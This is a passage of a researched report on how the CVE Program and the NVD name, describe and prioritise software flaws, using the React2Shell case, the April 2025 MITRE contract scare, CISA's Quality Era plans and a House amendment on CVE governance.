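# Who runs the world's vulnerability records, and can they cope with AI?

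## How a software flaw gets its number and description

Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has given publicly known software flaws common identifiers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for the program, and MITRE, a US nonprofit, operates it under a federal contract. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a second service, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies CVE records and adds weakness types, product names and other details to many of them. Security teams and government agencies worldwide use both.

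A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to read what should be secret, change what should stay as it is, or stop something from working. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define it roughly this way and exclude bugs that have no effect on security.

Defenders need a common name for each flaw because software makers build on shared components, so the same flaw can appear in many products. The finder, the makers, the scanner companies and the national agencies will each describe it in their own words. Without a common name, a company cannot tell whether two warnings concern the same flaw, or whether an update it already installed fixes a flaw now in the news. A CVE ID, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number, provides that name.

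### From private report to published record

React is a free library from Meta that developers use to build websites. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported to Meta that a stranger could run their own code on a server that used certain React components by sending it a specially built web request. The flaw is now CVE-2025-55182, nicknamed React2Shell. According to the timeline in React (2025), Meta's security researchers confirmed the report on 30 November. The React team had a fix on 1 December and began working that day with hosting companies and open-source projects to test it and put temporary protections in place. The team released the fix and announced the flaw on 3 December.

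This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, and both keep quiet until a fix is ready, because an announcement informs attackers as well as defenders. Until then, a few people know about the flaw and everyone else is exposed without knowing it. In this case, that period lasted four days. The CVE Program lets its members choose their own disclosure policies.

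Meta reserved CVE-2025-55182 on 8 August, almost four months before Davidson's report, and assigned it to this flaw on 2 December, according to GCVE (2025), a European database that republishes CVE records. Meta could do so because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organization with permission to assign CVE IDs within an agreed scope. CNAs can reserve IDs before they have flaws to assign them to. While an ID is only reserved, the public cannot see which product or flaw it covers. Meta published the record at 15:40 UTC on 3 December. The program's rules recommend that a CNA publish the record within 24 hours of disclosing the ID and require it to do so within 72 hours.

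The rules also give the CNA whose scope fits best, often the product's maker, the first opportunity to assign a number. That is sensible because the maker knows the code, but it also puts the maker in the awkward position of ruling on its own mistakes. If a flaw is already public and the maker refuses to assign a number or stays silent for 72 hours, a Root (an organization that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign a number within a further 72 hours. Many makers are not CNAs. They can apply to MITRE, the CNA of last resort, and the finder can apply if they will not cooperate. In its guide *What is CVE?*, the US coordination center CERT/CC invites finders who cannot reach a maker to ask it for help.

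React2Shell nearly ended up with two CVE IDs. Next.js, a popular website framework from the company Vercel, contains the vulnerable React code, and on 2 December GitHub, which is also a CNA, reserved CVE-2025-66478 for the problem in Next.js. Under the program's rules, products that share the vulnerable code share one ID. The entry for the second number, which GCVE (2025) also republishes, shows that GitHub rejected it as a duplicate about two and a half hours after Meta's record appeared. By then people were already using the number. *Decoding CVE-2025-66478*, from Veracode, which sells scanning tools, describes security dashboards full of alerts under the second number, and confusion when its status changed to "rejected" even though the vulnerability was as dangerous as before. It also attributes the rejection to the NVD instead of GitHub, an easy mistake because many people see CVE records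 only through the NVD.

### What the record contains and what NIST adds

Meta's part of the record consists of a two-sentence description, three affected packages with their version ranges, a severity score, a weakness type and two web links. The current rules require less: one product that is or may be affected, the type or cause of the flaw, a description in English, and one public source other than the record itself. They do not require a severity score or a machine-readable product name. Since August 2026, a CNA that cannot yet determine the cause may say so and add it later. A valid record can therefore contain very little that a defender's software can use.

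Enrichment is the work of adding what is missing. It draws on three standards, and they answer different questions.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a set of judgments about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. For React2Shell, Meta judged that an attacker could easily strike over the network without having an account or tricking a user. It also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component, and that the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability were all high. Each judgment was the most severe one available, which produced a score of 10.0.

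The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the kinds of mistakes programmers make. React2Shell is CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, which means a program rebuilds its internal objects from data a stranger sent. The label helps a developer look for the same mistake elsewhere, but it doesn't help anyone find out who runs the faulty product.

Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is a scheme of standard product names that software can compare automatically. The core of the name for Next.js is "vercel:next.js", and a CPE entry adds version limits. The NVD maintains the authoritative dictionary of these names. Meta's record contained no CPE names.

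According to the NVD, a NIST staff member first reads the sources that the record links to and searches the web for more. They then pick a CWE type from a shortened list, add a CVSS score if nobody else has, and write the CPE entry. A second person checks the result. In this case NIST left Meta's score alone and chose the same weakness type, so it mainly contributed the list of products, most importantly Next.js, which Meta's record does not name. React's announcement did name it, along with five other frameworks and tools. Since April 2026 NIST has done this work only for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in certain critical software.

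The order of events after publication matters as much as the content. The times below come from the two records at GCVE, the change history in NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), and the running updates in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) by the security company Rapid7.

| Time after publication | Event |
|---|---|
| 35 minutes | The NVD receives its copy of the record |
| 2 hours 23 minutes | GitHub rejects the duplicate number |
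| About 30 hours | Rapid7 confirms that a working attack program is public |
| About 47 hours | CISA lists the flaw as exploited by attackers |
| About 50 hours | NIST adds the weakness type and product names |

### The scanner alert

Suppose a company runs its website on Next.js 15.3.4. A scanner compares the company's software inventory with the CPE entries in the NVD. NIST's entry covers Next.js from version 15.3.0 up to, but not including, 15.3.6, so the scanner raises an alert with the CVE ID, the score and a link to the fix.

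Without the CPE entry, a scanner of this type cannot match a flaw to the software it affects. For its first 50 hours in the NVD, the React2Shell record had a score of 10.0 but nothing linking it to Next.js. During the last 20 of those hours, anyone could download a working attack. The company would have received no alert and could have assumed it was safe.

The text already in the record could not easily replace the missing names. Meta's record gives the vendor as "Meta" and the products as "react-server-dom-webpack" and two related packages, while NIST's dictionary has "facebook" and "react". A program that compares the strings will find no match. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) gives a similar example from Log4j, a logging component notorious for a 2021 flaw. It has one name as a file on disk, another in the catalogue Java developers download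 it from, and a third as a CPE. If the matching fails, the scanner misses real flaws or reports false ones. Even with the correct name, a scanner can flag software that is already safe, because some distributors repair an old version without changing its version number.

Some scanners don't depend on CPE. Some of these draw on databases such as OSV and the GitHub Advisory Database, which list flaws by the package names developers use, so they can match flaws to software without NIST. Others test the running server directly. On 4 December, a day before NIST's product names appeared, Davidson (2025) recommended scanners of this kind from the firm Assetnote in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*. The delay might have mattered little to a company with such tools, but one that relied on the NVD alone had to learn of the flaw from the news.

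### Naming, describing and ranking

This case involves three separate jobs that people often confuse: naming a flaw, describing it, and deciding how urgent it is. Naming means deciding that something is a single flaw, distinct from all others, and giving it an ID. The dispute over the duplicate number was about naming. Describing means stating what the flaw is and which products have it. Meta and NIST gave different descriptions, both correct but incomplete. Deciding how urgent the flaw is requires facts that neither a name nor a description supplies, chiefly whether anyone is using it in attacks and whether attackers can reach the defender's own systems.

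*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) reviews evidence against treating CVSS scores as a measure of urgency, as many organizations do. The score takes little account of actual attacks, and the same person may score the same flaw differently a few months apart. In one earlier test, more than 80% of the flaws that the exploitability part of CVSS had marked as likely targets were never exploited.

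CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists only flaws for which there is credible evidence of attacks. In February 2026 it had 1,513 entries, less than half of one percent of the NVD's total of about 332,000 records. US civilian agencies have to fix each listed flaw by a set date. CISA staff update the catalog by hand and almost never at weekends, so a flaw's absence from it is not evidence that nobody is exploiting it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that a flaw will be attacked within the next 30 days. Its estimate for React2Shell was 82% in June 2026.

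React2Shell's CVSS score stayed at 10.0 from the start, but the flaw became more urgent. CISA first gave federal agencies until 26 December to deal with it, and on 9 December the deadline listed in the NVD changed to 12 December.

Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads vulnerability response and coordination at CISA, expects the CVE Program to grow along with the number of flaws. She worries more about whether organizations can work out which flaws need attention now, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

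### Who does what

CISA is the program's sole federal sponsor. It is also a top-level Root, which means it heads a hierarchy of Roots and CNAs. It adds its own assessments to published records, as it did for React2Shell. MITRE is the program's secretariat, a CNA of last resort, and the other top-level Root that Government Executive names.

The CVE Board advises the program, and the NVD's introduction to the program refers to it as an advisory board. Under the program's rules, the Board also approves every rule change, grants exceptions, makes the final decision when CNAs cannot agree on who covers what, and can strip a CNA of its status.

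Below the top level, Roots recruit CNAs, help them join and monitor the quality of their records. More than 530 CNAs assign IDs and publish records. They include software companies, open-source projects, researchers, bug bounty firms and national response teams. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became a CNA in 2024 and a Root in November 2025.

NIST adds its data to a CVE record only after the record is published. It does not assign CVE IDs and cannot reject them. If the NVD shut down, flaws would still get their numbers, but the scanners and foreign databases that use NIST's additions would lose that data.

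### Dependence outside the United States

The React2Shell record appears in many countries' systems, including the American additions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces Meta's description word for word and lists NIST's product names, including "facebook". In Luxembourg, CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-55182* (2025) displays the NVD's version and publication time through a feed labelled "fkie_nvd". BGD e-GOV CIRT's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)*, from Bangladesh's government response team, refers readers to the NVD. SingCERT (2025), Singapore's counterpart, publishes bulletins that list CVE IDs with their scores and refer readers to the NVD for details.

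Even the more independent systems use CVE numbers. ENISA's European Vulnerability Database (EUVD) has its own identifiers but relies on CVE IDs. It also keeps its own list of exploited flaws, and CIRCL's *CVE-2025-55182 (GCVE-0-2025-55182)* shows that React2Shell is listed there under its CVE number. GCVE's identifier for the flaw is the CVE number with a different prefix. According to Mandl and Mandl, Japan's national database and the two Chinese ones issue their own identifiers and cross-reference CVE, and the Chinese databases also have their own processes for collecting and assessing flaws. EPSS scores only published CVE records.

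The CVE program's rules, like its data, are used outside the United States. A European company that becomes a CNA under ENISA's Root must follow the same rules as Meta, accept the program's terms of use and submit its records in the program's format. Organizations around the world also use the KEV catalog to help decide what to fix first, though its deadlines bind only US agencies.

Some warnings depend on these databases more than others. A bulletin that links to the NVD could easily link to something else. INCIBE's product table would be much harder to replace, because somebody would have to do the work that NIST's staff now do. Some warnings hardly need either database. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, listed the affected versions and frameworks in its React2Shell advisory and cited React's announcement for them.

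### Four meanings of sovereignty

Governments that ask for more "sovereignty" over vulnerability records may mean any of four things, and a measure that secures one can leave the others unchanged.

Funding is the simplest kind of control. A single government agency currently pays for the work and could stop. That risk became clear in April 2025, when MITRE warned that its federal funding was about to run out. Additional funders would reduce the risk without changing who assigns the numbers.

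Naming is already spread more widely. About a fifth of all CNAs are European, and ENISA has said it wants to become a top-level Root alongside CISA and MITRE. But MITRE, as secretariat, gives final approval to every CNA's scope, and the Board controls the rules.

A country that only wants to hold the records can do so easily, since they are public and several European sites already keep copies. If the American supply stopped, those copies would preserve everything up to that day. To produce records with product names for later flaws, the country would need people who could do NIST's part of the job.

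No public database contains early knowledge of flaws. Between 29 November and 3 December 2025, the people who knew about React2Shell were Davidson, Meta, the React team and, toward the end, a number of hosting companies and open-source projects. React's timeline mentions no government. A country that funded the CVE Program, ran its Roots and kept the best database in the world would still have learned of this flaw on 3 December with everyone else, unless a law or an agreement had required someone to tell it sooner.

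## The April 2025 contract scare and what it showed

On 15 April 2025, in a letter quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE Board that MITRE's contract to run the CVE Program and several related programs would expire the next day. Barsoum expected any break in service to damage national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure, but added that the government was making "considerable efforts" to keep MITRE in its role.

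The letter leaked almost immediately. In *CVE Marches On* (2025), Board member Tod Beardsley says he heard of it in about a dozen chat groups before seeing it in his own email.

### What an expired contract would have stopped

MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the CVE website would stay up but that no new records would be added after 16 April. According to CPO Magazine, the existing database would also have remained available on GitHub. The Record's *CISA pledges to continue backing CVE Program after April funding fiasco* (2025) later reported that the website would eventually have closed too. In the short run, defenders would have kept the existing records but received no new ones.

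The contract paid for few of those entries directly. CNAs write most of them at their own expense. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo as CISA, board members debate path forward* reports that US tax dollars paid for about 2,264 new records, or 9.6% of the total, in the six months to mid-September 2025. But all the CNAs depended on the central service that takes in their records and publishes them in one place.

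CNAs could have kept naming some vulnerabilities without that service for a while, using IDs they had already reserved. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of IDs as a precaution, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). A software maker could have published a reserved ID in its own announcement, but the NVD would have had no new record to copy, and a scanner that relies on the NVD would have had nothing to match.

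Matt Tait, chief operating officer of the security firm Corellium, told KrebsOnSecurity that without the service, companies would have had to watch many other places for news of flaws. He expected them to make more mistakes about which updates to install first, and so to run vulnerable software for longer. The service never stopped, so nobody can say how fast this would have happened.

### CISA's change of course

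CISA's first public response confirmed the warning. In a statement that ThreatDown reproduces, a spokesperson said the agency's contract with MITRE "will lapse after April 16th" and that it was urgently working to limit the effects. Late that night, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it without negotiating a new one. According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, the agency announced this on Wednesday morning, and a spokesperson said the extension was for 11 months.

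By then others had started planning for a program that did not depend on this contract. Several Board members had announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, a few hours before CISA's statement, and CIRCL in Luxembourg was developing GCVE as a more decentralized system, as CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported. CISA said it had already acted the night before, although the timing made the extension look like a response to the foundation.

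The Board met on Wednesday afternoon. According to the CVE Board (2025) minutes, a member representing CISA said that support for the program went "straight up to the top" of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. Beardsley wrote afterwards that CISA and MITRE had both assured the Board, repeatedly and very clearly, that the program would continue. The members agreed that they had to prevent a repeat, but the minutes record no specific plan.

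### What the contract was worth

News reports usually give the value of the contract as $57.8 million, which matches the entry at HigherGov, a site that republishes US government spending records. That figure is a ceiling for 23 months of work, including the option period. Besides CVE, the order pays for the CWE list of weakness types and for systems engineering and acquisition advice under the heading "capability delivery". HigherGov estimates that the whole order supports 167 full-time staff, while The Record counts only about a dozen analysts supporting the CVE Program.

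The table compares this order with the one before it, a one-year order in HigherGov's records, and a smaller one that HigherGov lists for the following September.

| Order to MITRE | Period | Ceiling | Committed by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year order | April 2023 to April 2024 | $24.7 million | $18.2 million |
| Order at the center of the scare | April 2024 to April 2025, with an option to March 2026 | $57.8 million | $24.2 million as of 16 April 2025 |
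| CVE support services | September 2025 to August 2026 | $8.2 million | $8.2 million |

KrebsOnSecurity gives another figure from federal spending data, about $40 million awarded in the previous year. None of these sums reliably shows what the CVE Program alone costs. The $8.2 million order comes closest because its description mentions only CVE, but it may cover just part of the work.

### Whether money was the problem

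CISA soon disputed the press coverage. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman, then the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, wrote that there was "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue", which CISA had resolved before the contract lapsed. He added that the program had suffered no interruption. His successor, Chris Butera, gave The Record the same explanation in August 2025. A CISA official later said, in a statement quoted by Government Executive, that a "broad internal contracting review" had briefly delayed the renewal.

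The claim about service holds up. MITRE, the Board's minutes and Beardsley all agree that nothing stopped.

Much of the evidence also supports CISA's position that money was not the problem. The option was already in the contract, and the order was $33.6 million below its ceiling. In the published passages of the letter, Barsoum mentions an expiring contracting pathway but not a shortage of funds. The delay has a plausible administrative explanation. CISA had placed the CVE order under a larger DHS contract with MITRE. According to HigherGov's records, that contract dated from March 2020 and had a five-year term, which would have ended about a month before the scare. Hartman's statement does not mention this, so it may have had nothing to do with the delay.

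Two statements from the time fit CISA's account less well. On 15 April, CISA's own spokesperson said that the contract would lapse, so the reporters whom Hartman later corrected had good reason to believe it. On 16 April, after the extension, Barsoum said that CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the programs going, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*. The phrase suggests that somebody still had to find the next increment, or at least approve it, but it does not prove that CISA was short of money, because agencies often fund long contracts in increments.

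MITRE also had reason to take an unsigned renewal seriously that month. CISA had already terminated several other contracts or let them lapse, two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW. MITRE was also about to lay off some 442 staff after the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency canceled more than $28 million of its contracts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. Until the last day, MITRE would have found it hard to tell whether the renewal was late or canceled.

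In an announcement quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, the CVE Foundation objected to tying a resource that the whole world uses to "a single government sponsor". That objection holds even if money is not short, and CISA's later explanation strengthens it. If the official is right, a general review of contracts held up the renewal until the night before expiry, although nobody at CISA had found fault with the program or decided to save money on it. Defenders in other countries could do nothing about the delay.

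Critics can overstate how close the program came to stopping. Barsoum's warning was conditional, and CISA said from the start that it was trying to maintain the service. The agency might have found another way to keep MITRE working for a few days if the option had gone unsigned.

Several people close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had also been in limbo until the last minute in earlier years. Spending records fit that account, since the previous order ended on 16 April 2024 and the next one began the following day. Still, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA points out that her agency and DHS have kept the program running without a lapse for more than 26 years, Government Executive reports.

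On this evidence, CISA is probably right that the immediate problem was a late renewal, not a lack of money. But the difference matters less to anyone who depends on CVE records than CISA implies, because new records would have stopped coming either way.

### From the extension to a new contract

The option moved the expiry date to 16 March 2026, but worry about funding continued. The CVE Board (2025) minutes for 28 May list funding stability as a top concern among CNAs, and the Board agreed to send CISA questions about money and governance. In August a CISA representative promised the members long-term support, according to the CVE Board (2025) minutes. In September CISA said it was evaluating "potential mechanisms for diversified funding", which would mean bringing in other payers.

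The $8.2 million order covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026, ending more than five months after the feared March date. CISA pays for it, but under a contract that NIST holds with MITRE, so it does not depend on the DHS contract used for the earlier orders. Some CVE work therefore had money beyond March well before anyone announced a solution.

On 21 January 2026, the CVE Board heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that operations and planning extended well beyond then (CVE Board, 2026). The minutes do not record who gave this assurance or what it was based on.

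CSO Online reported on 9 March, a week before the old contract's final date, that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and removed the looming expiry. Citing unnamed sources, it added that CVE appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a Board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said on the record that, as he understood it, CVE had previously competed for leftover money, and CISA would now fund it before allocating what remained.

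Allor was describing an understanding of the arrangement, not a document. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told CSO Online that the program was "fully funded", which is consistent with a protected line but does not confirm one. MITRE's spokesperson said only that MITRE remained committed to CVE. The end of the March deadline is well supported, while the protected line is credibly reported but not officially confirmed.

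The contract remained secret even from the Board. A member had filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records, for details of MITRE's work and pay. The government denied the request because it wasn't detailed enough, according to the CVE Board (2025) minutes of 3 September. CISA's representative said government staff could not advise the member on how to write a successful request. On 7 January 2026, a member again asked to see the contract, and MITRE's secretariat again said it could not provide it, the CVE Board (2026) minutes show. The same thing happened two weeks later. MITRE cites legal protections around the agreement, CSO Online reports.

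One of CSO Online's anonymous sources called the result a "mystery contract with a mystery number". Because of the secrecy, the Board cannot check how long the new agreement lasts, so it cannot tell CNAs when the next renewal is due. It also cannot compare what MITRE delivers with what it promised. Allor complained that CISA and MITRE say they serve the public good without disclosing how they measure it.

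In September 2026, CISA published plans for governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 19 November 2026) describes them as mainly a response to the rising number of flaws. It mentions the 2025 scare as background and reports no new threat to the contract.

### What the new contract leaves in place

The renegotiation dealt with the contract's expiry date. If the report of a protected funding line is correct, it also made CVE less likely to lose out to other projects inside CISA. MITRE still operates CVE, and CISA is still its only federal sponsor. DHS has also renewed its larger contract with MITRE, again without competition and with a ceiling of $400 million, according to HigherGov. Neither CISA nor MITRE has published enough to show whether that contract now covers the CVE work.

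A protected line inside CISA's budget also cannot help much if CISA's own funding is late. During a 2026 shutdown of DHS, MeriTalk reported that the department had gone without a full-year budget since 1 October 2025. CVE apparently kept running, since Cerkovnik could still describe its record in August as free of lapses. But the shutdown arose from a dispute over immigration enforcement, unrelated to software flaws. Governments outside the United States that rely on CVE have no vote in such disputes, and the new contract does not change that.

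No law specifically requires CISA to run the CVE program. Moira Bergen, a senior Democratic staff member on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) that CISA has the authority to do the work but no specific instruction to do it, which makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency to account. An amendment that would have changed this never reached a vote in the full House. CVE is reportedly a priority for CISA now, but until Congress acts, later leadership could change that.

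## The case for keeping the program under United States sponsorship

After the 2025 scare, many people who depend on CVE records wanted the program to rely less on one agency. CISA instead decided to lead the program more actively. CISA (2025) gave its reasons in a short vision paper on 10 September 2025. Nick Andersen, then the agency's head of cybersecurity and later its acting director, made the same case more bluntly in an essay from the same period, *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*.

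### Why CISA wants a government in charge

CISA calls the program a public good and wants its data to stay free and open to everyone. The central service still needs funding, and CISA does not want the software industry to provide it. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product can tell its customers or limit the disclosure to protect its sales and reputation. If such companies funded the program, they would gain influence over the rules on disclosure. CISA also thinks other stewardship models could be less stable. It compares software with cars, aircraft, medicines and medical devices, where safety already depends on accountability to government.

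Andersen also argues that there is "no national cyber defense without a reliable, government-led system" for identifying vulnerabilities, and that private entities put shareholder value ahead of national security. CISA builds its KEV catalog of exploited flaws on CVE numbers, so the agency's own work suffers if the numbers become unreliable.

The point about shareholders does not apply to CISA's main rival, the CVE Foundation, which several Board members announced during the scare. The foundation is a nonprofit, as is MITRE, which CISA pays to run the program. The worry about donors is more serious, because a nonprofit that relied on software companies' contributions could come under their influence even without shareholders. That is a reason to avoid depending on vendors' money, but it does not rule out a body funded by several governments, and CISA's own vision says the agency is looking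 at other sources of funding.

Vendors also have considerable influence already. As CNAs, they make the first decision on flaws in their own products. Tod Beardsley, who sits on the Board and was a section chief at CISA before 2025, describes the Board in an analysis for runZero as "pretty heavy with U.S.-based software vendors". Federal sponsorship has not kept these companies out, but it does mean that none of them pays for the central service, which has some value when a vendor and the person who found a flaw disagree.

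Andersen calls CISA a "neutral steward". That is believable between software companies but harder to accept between countries, because CISA is, by the essay's own description, accountable to the American people for protecting the nation's infrastructure. A foreign government may have no complaint about CISA's conduct and still not regard it as neutral.

### The record and the network

CISA's other main argument is its record, which its officials describe as more than 26 years without a lapse. The program is that old, but CISA dates from 2018 and DHS from 2002, and Andersen claims only "more than a decade" for the agency. The US government did pay throughout. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* commends it for that, although the institute wants other countries to share the cost and governance to be more inclusive. The CVE Foundation has no comparable record. Still,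 the program came within hours of stopping in April 2025, which the unbroken record does not show.

CISA also argues that the program is less American than its funding suggests. The program had more than 460 CNAs at the time of the vision and more than 530 by August 2026. The United States pays mainly for the center of this network. Andersen promises that CISA will not dictate outcomes from Washington. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, then CISA's head of vulnerability response, welcomed growing foreign participation and called CVE "a global program and not just a U.S.-centric program", Government Executive reported.

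The network addresses complaints about control better than complaints about dependence. It spreads the labor and much of the naming across 530 organizations, but they all publish through one service and would all lose it at the same time.

Some of the companies whose influence CISA fears are content to work with it. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord coalition of technology firms, supports working with CISA to improve the program and asks for stable, transparent funding.

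### From growth to quality

CISA calls the years up to 2025 the program's "Growth Era" and promises a "Quality Era" to follow. The vision lists six lines of effort:

- a more varied advisory board, with more foreign governments, researchers, open-source developers and users of the data
- continued federal investment, with other funding under review
- faster modernization of the program's systems and website
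- regular publication of milestones and performance figures
- better data in the records
- better service from the CNAs of last resort

As evidence of progress, CISA reported that 79.9% of the CNAs that published a record in the six months to August 2025 included a CVSS score and a CWE weakness type, up 9.4 percentage points from a year earlier.

The figure makes the data look better than it is. It counts organizations, so a CNA with two records weighs as much as one with two thousand, and it ignores whether records include product names. Meta's React2Shell record would have counted as a success, although it had no CPE names.

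In September 2026 CISA followed the vision with a white paper, *CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*. It describes quality in four areas and suggests ways to measure each. The table draws on *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) and *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026).

| Area | Aim | Measures that CISA suggests |
|---|---|---|
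| Governance | Transparent and effective decisions | Speed of decisions; how quickly the program finds and resolves conflicts of interest |
| Participation | Broad and active membership worldwide | Number and diversity of active CNAs |
| Data infrastructure | Systems that support the program's core functions | Uptime; performance of the interfaces that other software uses |
| Record content | Records that defenders can rely on | Share of records that meet set criteria; how often records need correcting after publication |

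CISA argues that no one area is enough without the others. For example, for every record to include a product name, the Board would have to change the rules, hundreds of CNAs would have to follow them, and the submission system would have to reject records that did not comply.

But the sharpest criticism of the white paper is that it does not propose that change. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group that wants to extend PURL, another scheme for naming software, to commercial products, told Starks that he supported everything in the paper, along with "the flag, motherhood and apple pie". But he thinks it does not address the program's most important problem, the large and growing share of new records that have no machine-readable product identifier. Alrich has his own proposal to promote, but the facts support him. The program's current rules do not require such an identifier, and NIST now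 adds the missing identifiers to only some records.

Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck objects that the program could already calculate many of the suggested measures but does not publish them. Mascellino adds that CISA has set no targets or deadlines. Without a starting figure, nobody outside the program can tell whether the Quality Era has improved anything. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype welcomes the wider view of quality but wants to see better data before he believes in the new era.

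The omission is especially awkward for CISA, which claims to be more accountable than a private body would be. CISA has shown with the 79.9% figure that it can measure such things when it chooses to. Condon concedes that CISA and the program are well placed to set and enforce standards for records, which is an argument for leaving the job with CISA, provided that it sets and enforces them.

### What the defense bill amendment would have changed

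CISA still has no specific legal duty to run CVE. In June 2026 two House Democrats, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed creating one through an amendment to the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. Members of Congress often attach other measures to the annual defense bill because Congress has passed one every year since 1961.

The amendment would have placed the program formally within CISA. Beardsley saw this as the biggest change, because it would have given the government the operating authority that MITRE now has. CISA and NIST would have had to write a joint ten-year plan to modernize both CVE and the NVD. Enrichment would have become part of the program's official mission, and a new Board would have decided what information records should include, according to Nextgov/FCW.

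The new Board would have looked very different from the present one. The table follows Beardsley's account of both.

| | Board in mid-2026 | Board under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 21 full members and 3 liaisons | At most 15 members |
| Permanent seats | None set by law | Up to seven, for CISA, NIST and designated top-level Roots |
| Other seats | Mostly US software vendors, with some researchers and a few open-source and international members | Rotating seats for CNAs, academics, researchers, software and industrial-systems experts, and foreign officials |
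| Foreign governments | No seats | Eligible for rotating seats |
| CISA's power | 3 of the 24 seats, no power to appoint | The director appoints all rotating members and can remove members only for cause |
| Terms | No fixed limit | Three or five years for the first rotating members |

At least five of the first rotating members would have come from the existing Board, so most of the other Board members could have lost their places. CISA's director would have had to consider recommendations from Congress, the Secretary of Commerce, industry, academia and others, but would have made the final choice. The mix of rotating members closely resembles the one CISA asked for in its vision. The permanent seats might also have helped Europe, because ENISA wants to become a top-level Root.

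Beardsley, who might have lost his own seat, found a lot to like. He wants the Board to have real authority over the program's operator, so it can demand better descriptions and machine-readable data. That would have given the Board a way to fix the problem Alrich describes. He was less impressed by the ten-year plan. The text does not deal directly with the flood of reports from AI tools, ways of spreading publication across several organizations, or preserving the web pages that records cite. He doubts these problems can wait for a ten-year plan.

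He also feared that an explicitly American program would encourage other countries to build their own numbering systems, undoing 25 years of work to get everyone to use the same one. But he points out that other countries cooperate readily with NASA and with NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, even though both clearly belong to the United States. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because foreign scientists who use NASA's data do not usually need an American program's permission to name what they find.

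### What happened to the amendment in the House

Accounts conflict on what happened to the amendment. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments the full House may consider and lists them in a "rule", which the House must approve before debate can begin. Government Executive reported that the committee did not select this amendment. Beardsley wrote that the committee allowed it, as Amendment 812, but that the House voted down the rule before anyone could debate the amendment.

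Beardsley is right that the House rejected a rule, but the amendment was almost certainly not in it. The House Rules Committee (2026) issued the rule on 29 June, and the House defeated it the next day, according to ModernAction's *House NDAA and SAVE Act floor standoff*. Most of the list attached to the rule is in alphabetical order by sponsor, and it goes directly from Plaskett of the Virgin Islands to Randall of Washington, with no Ramirez in between. The amendment's number, 812, does not show that it was included. The committee's numbers run past 1,300, far more than the amendments it allowed, so they evidently cover every amendment that members submitted.

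The House returned to the bill in July under a new rule. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which lists the amendments for that debate, has the same gap between Plaskett and Randall and no entry for Whitesides. House records therefore support Government Executive's version. The difference has some political importance, because an amendment blocked by an unrelated dispute would have had a better chance of being revived than one the committee had passed over.

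As of early December 2026, the proposal is not law and the full House has not voted on it. In the summer, Beardsley found no mention of CVE in the Senate's bill. The negotiators who merge the House and Senate versions could still add the proposal, although neither version contains it.

### How much a law should prescribe

In June, CISA declined to comment on the amendment. By August it had reviewed the text, and Cerkovnik said a law defining the program's importance would be "very helpful" and might protect support for it. She warned Congress against spelling out how the program must operate. She gave the example of a new pilot that lets selected AI companies assign CVE numbers. The program may also need leaders with AI expertise, and narrow legal rules about who may sit on its boards or how new members join could make such changes harder. She did not say that this amendment would have blocked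 the pilot.

The warning is reasonable, because software changes faster than Congress amends laws, and a fixed number of seats could look wrong within a few years. But CISA also has an interest in keeping its discretion, and some of the detail she worries about is there to limit the agency, such as the rule that the director may remove Board members only for cause. A law could leave technical methods and admission rules to the Board while still setting out CISA's duty, protecting Board members and requiring published performance figures. None of those three provisions would slow the program's response to AI.

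### A smaller agency without a confirmed director

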